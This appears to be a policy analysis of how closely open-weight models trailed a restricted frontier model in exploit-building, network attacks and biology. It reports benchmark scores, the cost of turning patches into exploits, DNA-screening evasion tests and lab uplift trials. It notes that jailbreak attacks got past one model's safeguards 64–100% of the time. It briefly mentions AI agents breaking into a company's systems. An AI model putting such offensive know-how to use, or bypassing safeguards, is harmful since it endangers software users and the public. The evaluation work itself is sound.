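Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find flaws in software and build working exploits for them. These are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. For example, an attacker might find a flaw by spotting code that lets outside data overwrite a program's memory. To exploit it, they have to work out an input that makes the program run their code instead of just crashing. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models most clearly in building exploits, so open-weight models had the most catching up to do there.

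### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one scale. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, models would have reached that score around November 2026. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

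Some people nevertheless thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the confusion. First, some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, received a much stronger one. Second, both models scored near the maximum on several of the tests that people first used to compare them.

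In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

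Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out after the announcement and showed a much bigger gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component, along with the fix for each. The top stage is full code execution, which in a browser is like taking control of a tab. Mythos Preview reached it for 21 of the 41, with up to six attempts at each. No other model reached it in the standard harness.

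ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used software. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so in 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench itself, but ExploitBench's creators checked the results on their benchmark.

A few easy flaws can raise such scores a lot. According to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card (*Section 3*), the model achieved full code execution in 72.4% of attempts on a test using the Firefox browser. When Anthropic removed the two flaws the model exploited most often, this fell to 4.4%. Mythos Preview was still well ahead of Opus 4.6 on that test. It could use four different flaws to run code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

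### A smaller advance in finding flaws

Project Glasswing produced a surge in reported security flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more high-severity and critical flaws than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262% more in May. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

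The new model was probably only part of the reason. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, so companies were searching much harder than before. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal prominence to more capable models and to Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering their results.

Models before Mythos Preview could already find serious flaws. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in February, more than all sources reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 as high severity. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools.

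This makes it less surprising that open-weight models soon looked competitive at finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted detection tasks. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.

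These results are weak evidence that the open models had caught up even at finding flaws. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, which would hide any difference between the best models. GLM-5.3 may also do worse on unfamiliar code. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined.

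### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was the institute's first public measurement of the cyber lag. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as web exploitation or cryptography. A technical person with little security knowledge could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

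GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. The hardest level had only eight tasks, too few to say much about it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The results did not change when AISI gave the closed models 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks.

AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The task is to attack a simulated network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when it was released.

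AISI puts more weight on the narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. The network results also don't show whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the technical skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. Both lags were mostly shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI may have slightly overestimated both lags, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

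The open models were also much cheaper to use:

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a simulated network | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |
| One narrow task that both models in the pair always solved | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so users could pay different amounts. At the advertised prices, someone could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the network about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run.

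GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from just before the jump in April. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. Counting partial progress, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

### Kimi K3

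Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. The British and American institutes tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder put the leading American models at about 76%. The institutes found that K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20.

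K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three and a half months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

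How far behind K3 was therefore depends on how often a model has to succeed. An attacker who can try many networks may need only one success, so K3's single complete run matters more to them than its average. But one success in ten attempts gives a very uncertain estimate of K3's success rate. The institutes' form of access to K3 allowed only a few tests, and their overall cyber score for the model is based on ExploitBench alone.

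### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities. In the meantime, according to Axios, it gave selected security partners access and worked on the model's safeguards. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

A month later, Anthropic published its own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the method, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

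Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Mythos Preview's result in May was higher, at 21 flaws out of 41, but it counted a flaw if any of up to six attempts succeeded.

If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The two models could therefore be equally good at this task, or Mythos Preview could be ahead by as much as six points. The uncertainty is larger for flaws outside the benchmark, because the 410 attempts covered only 41 different flaws.

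Anthropic's internal benchmark has the same problem with small numbers. It measures how often a model can seize control of a program's execution in widely used open-source software. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had no successes. Chance could easily explain the difference between four successes and six.

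Anthropic also had security researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took about a day of the model's time and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit, with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 in usage fees. These sessions show that such work now takes little of an expert's time, but they are weaker evidence of how much the models would help novices, who might not know which software to target or notice when the model has gone wrong.

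Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially if governments and customers distrust open-weight models. Z.ai benefits if people think its model is as good as Anthropic's. Both companies therefore have a reason to present GLM-5.3 as highly capable, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rivals with opposite interests would be. CAISI, a better check, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated on 17 September that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Unlike many comparisons, CAISI's included American models available only to vetted users.

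### Four months or seven

Epoch AI's estimate is longer than CAISI's. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had the highest Cyber ECI of any open-weight model and scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The main estimates for 2026 are these:

| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Measure | Matching frontier model or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
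| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Several cyber benchmarks | About April 2026 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 |

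The jump in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could explain most of the disagreement over GLM-5.3's lag. If GLM-5.3's true ability falls between the two, dating it by the next model up, Mythos Preview, gives a lag of about four months at its announcement, while dating it by the last model it beat, Opus 4.6, gives about six.

On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 appears to fall between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Z.ai reported that the model completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, according to the news site My Big Plunge, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6 and 157 for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Z.ai adjusted the time limit for the model's speed and used a slightly smaller set of tasks.

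It also matters which date the six to seven months are counted back from. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed outside Anthropic. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, gives March or April, which includes the release of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's general estimate from May included time spent waiting for the next open release, and its summary of the cyber result is compatible with either date. If Epoch AI counted back from October, there may be almost no disagreement.

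The estimates also cover different skills. Anthropic's closest comparison covers exploits for one component of one browser, while the Cyber ECI includes attacks on simulated networks, hacking puzzles and web applications. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, which may have raised its exploit scores more than its other skills. Irregular's tests of longer attacks fit this explanation. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

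Differences in the software used to run the models add several percentage points of uncertainty to their scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one government assessment and 24% in another two weeks later. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% CAISI reported for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found the two models nearly level. But Z.ai ran its model in different software, so the agreement could be partly luck.

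The results suggest that within five months GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, sooner than Anthropic had predicted, but was further behind in cyber work as a whole. GLM-5.3 was still behind the frontier in August because closed models had also improved. Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own comparison, almost 24 points above GLM-5.3. In the July tests, the leading American models achieved full code execution on nearly half the flaws. If that figure reflects one attempt per flaw, their success rate was about four times the 12% that Anthropic measured for GLM-5.3.

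For judging the restriction itself, the comparison with Mythos Preview still matters more than the gap to the newest model.

### The case against restriction

One argument against restriction is that it withholds very little. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, which was often more expensive and harder to get. AISLE, the security company whose tests showed that small models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, claimed its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. If an open-weight model matches the restricted one within months, the restriction may mostly inconvenience honest users who aren't on the approved list.

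The first part of this argument is stronger for finding flaws than for building exploits, where no openly available model came close to Mythos Preview until August. The lack of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5 went on public sale in April is weak evidence that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated, though some people took it as a sign that they were. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and Epoch AI found it much worse at building exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing participants received.

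Supporters of restriction accept that it is temporary but argue that a few months are enough to fix a great deal of software. Anthropic says Glasswing participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The blogger jyn is alarmed that almost anyone can now run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night, but credits Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, with doing "a lot of good" before that happened.

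How much good depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of *T* months, and it takes *d* months to write, publish and install each fix. By the end of the head start, the share of those flaws that users have actually closed is

1 − *d*/*T*.

*T* was about 4.7 months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If fixes take one month to reach users, 79% are in place by the end of that period. The share falls to 36% if they take three months, and to zero if they take five. If defenders cut the time from three months to one and a half, the share rises to 68%, the same as if the restriction lasted twice as long.

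The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that attackers find every remaining flaw on the day they get a better model, but optimistic in counting only flaws that defenders found. Z.ai says that it and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects while testing its systems, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Only 53 were public when it announced GLM-5.3. Glasswing participants may have found some of the same flaws. But if Z.ai's count is roughly right, four months of searching with a better model still left many flaws for a trailing model to find.

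### Turning fixes into exploits

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Anyone who can work backwards from the fix to an exploit can attack users who haven't installed the update. Few people used to have the expertise to do this. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight without human help. It also built eight complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that source code. Anthropic's public models could do some of this too when the company turned their safeguards off.

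An open-weight model has since done similar work. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before Mozilla sends the update to users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the user.

These results can't show whether GLM-5.3 is as good at this as Mythos Preview, because Anthropic counted individual fixes while Epoch AI counted releases, which can contain many fixes. An attacker needs to succeed on only one fix in a release, so succeeding on a release is easier than succeeding on a fix picked in advance. The cost is more informative, because at $1,000 a criminal group could afford to attack each new release. That makes the days between a fix and its update more dangerous than they were when the same work required a specialist.

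The finding also complicates the case for a head start. Once a system is updated, nobody can exploit the flaws that Glasswing participants fixed. But each fix also helps attackers work out how to attack systems that haven't been updated, and GLM-5.3 made this easier. To protect people who update slowly, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix. This gives less protection if a model can learn enough from the code change alone.

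Firefox users whose browsers update automatically probably gained the most from the restriction. A hospital that takes months to update its systems gained much less, and may be worse off until it does. A longer restriction would help such a hospital only if it used the time to install fixes.

### Whether open models help defenders

Open-weight models also give strong tools to defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI haven't approved. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, says this is overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital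 can.

Each is right about some defenders. A maintainer of a small open-source project can use GLM-5.3 to find and fix flaws without applying for access, and the fix protects every user who installs it. A hospital with old equipment and few technical staff gains little from access to a model. As a compromise, Z.ai gave vetted partners access two weeks before everyone else. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the formula above, a two-week head start protects users only from flaws whose fixes reach them in less than two weeks.

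### Evidence of misuse

In the best-documented attack with one of these companies' models, Chinese state-sponsored hackers automated break-ins at large companies and foreign governments. They used a closed Anthropic model in September 2025, long before Mythos Preview. ASPI's *Operation Endgame targets global malware networks*, a news digest from an Australian think tank, cites reporting that the campaign had dozens of targets and involved more automation than Anthropic's investigators had seen before. Frontier models were thus already useful to capable attackers before they reached the level that led to the restriction.

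No comparable public account of an attack with GLM-5.3 seems to have appeared by the end of October 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because the weights had been available for about two months and investigators often need longer than that to find and describe an intrusion. Anthropic could also use records from its own service to investigate the 2025 campaign. No provider has such records when attackers run a model on their own computers, so misuse of open-weight models will probably be discovered less often.

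### What undefended tests leave out

Most of the evidence on open models comes from tests that are easier than a real attack in important ways. The Last Ones starts with the attacker already inside the network, and its designers made sure a path to full control exists. It has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location. ExploitGym also switches off some standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit.

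A model that does well on these tests could therefore still fail against a well-defended company. Active defenders would probably also widen the gap between open and closed models, because a weaker model makes more failed attempts that someone might notice. K3's nine incomplete runs on The Last Ones used up only tokens, but in a monitored network the first might have ended the attack.

Many real networks have nobody watching them either. Small businesses, schools and local governments often run old software without security staff, so the simulated network is a better guide to how vulnerable they are. The tests are least informative about the well-defended critical systems that OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

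## Biological skills: test scores, laboratory evidence and open models

Most of the evidence about AI and biology comes from written tests, because laboratory work is slow to check. These tests measure what a model knows, not what a person could do with its help. Open-weight models now beat specialists on several of them. The largest published laboratory trial used closed models from mid-2025 and found no clear effect on whether novices could finish the work.

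### What the tests measure

The simplest tests measure biological knowledge. UK AISI has a private set of over 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques and general biology. Specialists, most of them with PhDs, scored 38%. Models first exceeded that score in 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to about 61%, or 1.6 times the specialists' score.

In a troubleshooting test, the test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and has to explain why. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It covers practical problems in a virology laboratory but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The current version has 279 questions, 107 of which can be answered without an image. Virologists scored 21.1% on those 107.

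That figure looks low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one:

Accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*Ŝ*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ],

where *S*ᵢ is the set of correct statements for question *i*, *Ŝ*ᵢ is the set the model picked, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Suppose every question had six statements and each judgement were independent. Someone who judged 77% of statements correctly would score about 21%, and someone who judged 90% correctly would score 53%. A model with two and a half times the experts' score may therefore be only moderately better at judging each statement.

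In planning tests, models have to write a whole protocol. UK AISI scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. It had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024.

Only trials with people measure uplift directly. They compare participants who have a model with participants who have only the internet, on tasks at a desk or in a laboratory. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and the earlier ones were small, short or both, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

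The biological restrictions of 2025 therefore can't have been based on strong laboratory evidence. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 a month before Hong and colleagues began their trial, and OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High while the trial was running. Developers had to rely mainly on written tests and planning exercises. For a later model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI lists biological tests that require no laboratory work, including virology troubleshooting with images, open-ended questions about protocols, and questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually learn in the laboratory.

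### How open-weight models score

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, the middle of three levels, which calls for stronger safeguards. The lab said it would need a detailed study of possible threats before claiming more.

The best recent comparison comes from a developer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own new model, Beam. Reflection AI ran every model three times on each test, at its highest reasoning setting and without tools. Four of the tests come with a reference score for human experts. All figures are in per cent:

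| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert reference | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | Virology troubleshooting | 107 | 21.1 | GLM-5.2, 56.4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 52.0, Kimi K3 50.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31 | Beam, 61.0 | GLM-5.2 60.7, Kimi K3 60.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33 | Kimi K3, 59.3 | Qwen 3.8 Max 59.0, Beam 48.5 |
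| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14 | Kimi K3, 47.9 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2, GLM-5.3 37.5 |

The expert reference scores aren't all defined the same way. For the two middle tests, SecureBio says only that the reference is higher than the median score of experts who answered questions in their own specialism. But the models lead by enough that the difference in definition hardly matters. All 13 scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen test and 43.2% on the molecular biology test.

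One of the 13 was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out in August 2025, the month after OpenAI restricted ChatGPT agent. By these measures, an open-weight model was ahead of the expert references at almost the same time as developers took their first biological precautions. If the threshold for danger is doing better than experts on a virology test, open models crossed it more than a year ago.

The VCT scores are much less reliable for ranking the models. The test has about 100 questions and the models score near 50%, so the sampling error is around five points, and GLM-5.2's lead over Kimi K3 could be due to chance.

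A model's general rank also predicts these scores poorly. Kimi K3 and the older Kimi K2.6 both scored 50.5% on the VCT, although K3 is more than six points higher on the ECI. GLM-5.3 scored no more than 52%, below its predecessor, GLM-5.2, even though the post-training that separates them more than doubled Z.ai's reported score for building browser exploits. This would be expected if training on programming improves hacking but does little for virology. Training a model on biological tasks might well raise its biology scores sharply.

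Reflection AI also gave the models software tools and set them two tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench. In one, the model prepares a DNA design for manufacture. Eleven of the 13 models managed all ten designs at least once in three attempts, and GLM-5.2 was among three that never failed. The other tests whether a model can get a hazardous sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers use. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. Nobody ordered any DNA, and language models graded the results, so these scores don't show that a real supplier would have missed a hazardous sequence.

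### Why there is no biological lag in months

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the lag in biology. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. Reflection AI tested no closed models and left out Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo models.

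The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks. This is the nearest thing to an estimate of the gap in biology, but The Next Web gives no separate figure for it.

Comparing each model with the experts on its own test doesn't fill the gap, because the questions were different and the VCT's all-or-nothing marking inflates the ratio of model to expert scores. GLM-5.2 scored about 2.7 times as high as virologists on the VCT, while the best closed models of 2025 scored about 1.9 times as high as specialists on UK AISI's troubleshooting questions, but this doesn't mean that GLM-5.2 was ahead.

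A proper estimate would require giving the same questions to open-weight models and to dated closed models with their safeguards off, so that refusals don't distort the result. Open-weight models refuse less often. On SecureBio's set of high-risk biological requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, but none of the other ten models in Reflection AI's comparison refused more than 35.9%. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 somewhat more cautious than other Chinese models, though it still answered far more sensitive questions than American models.

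The 172 VCT questions that Reflection AI skipped all require an image. Novices in a laboratory often need help interpreting what they see, such as whether a culture is contaminated. UK AISI found that frontier models outperformed experts at troubleshooting from images only in mid-2025, about a year after they did so from text. Open-weight models may trail by more on images than on text, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

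### Novices working at a computer

Access to a model clearly helps novices with many written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study that used several of SecureBio's tests, including the VCT. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of answers right, and those who also had language models got over 17%. The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On the DNA design task from ABC-Bench, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778.

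The exception was a long-form virology exercise, where the group with models scored 0.534 and the group without scored 0.582. UK AISI got a different result when it asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The two exercises probably differed in difficulty and marking, so a model's effect on planning may depend a good deal on the task.

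The only such trial with named open-weight models is Reflection AI's, and it is very small. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user scored about 85% of that group's points. Some of the difference may also arise because Beam refuses more readily.

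The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices. It had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift, and a task on which nearly everyone scores zero can't distinguish a useless model from a fairly useful one. The trial does suggest that five hours with a leading open-weight model rarely makes a complete beginner a competent planner.

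### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task and a stock list that included materials they didn't need, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

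Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

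| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio, model group to internet group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated after the trial | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of people with models succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of people without. When the researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the group with models did better on 21 of them.

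The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI models help at least a little. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in the chain would overstate the benefit, since the same analysis puts it at only 1.32 for the whole core sequence. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had committed to reporting.

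Too few people completed the core tasks for the trial to reveal much about its main outcome. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete them. At the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if the odds had tripled, raising completion to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

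Models that beat experts on written tests may have helped so little in the laboratory partly because novices had no way of noticing their errors. Participants could get decent step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Many participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although people who used the models more heavily didn't do detectably better. UK AISI, however, reports that in its own unpublished studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

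### What a matching score shows about a trailing model

The trial included Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released under its stricter safeguards. It therefore provides some direct evidence of how much the models that prompted the 2025 precautions could help a novice without their classifiers, and suggests that the benefit is small or absent. If an open-weight model scores no higher than Opus 4 on biological tests, the best guess is that it helps novices about as little.

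The trial does not show that such a model is safe, since its results are compatible with a per-task benefit of more than twofold. It is also weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026. Kimi K3 has a higher ECI than GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Today's models are also better at using tools and working through long tasks, and the public has had another year of practice with AI models.

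Other features of the trial make real misuse look easier than it is. Participants had a working laboratory and materials, all of which someone with harmful intentions would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual.

Reflection AI rates the biological risk of its own model, Beam, as Limited, largely because Beam adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. This may be true of Beam, but the same argument applies to every release that is only slightly better than the last, so developers relying on it would never identify the release that crossed a capability threshold.

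### Help for people who already have skills

The concern extends beyond novices to well-resourced actors. Anthropic's policy has one threshold, CB-1, for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. In 2026 the company treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

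This is compatible with the disappointing result of the 2025 trial with undergraduates. Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models in that trial. A trained team can also tell a wrong sequence from a right one, ask better questions and test the answers, so it is hindered far less by the errors that caused the novices to fail. Hong and colleagues make a similar point to explain why their results differ from reports of AI speeding up professional scientists' work.

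Anthropic's statement is the company's judgement of its own closed frontier model, not the result of a trial. Nobody seems to have published a comparable assessment of how much an open-weight model helps trained biologists. This gap is more serious than the lack of a lag estimate for novices, because skilled groups are most able to use a model's knowledge and to run a large model on their own hardware.

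### Specialised biological models

Some AI systems are trained on protein or genetic sequences instead of general text, and can predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. A general ranking such as the ECI is almost useless for judging these systems. They are often small and openly available, so a research group far from the frontier in general AI can lead in this field.

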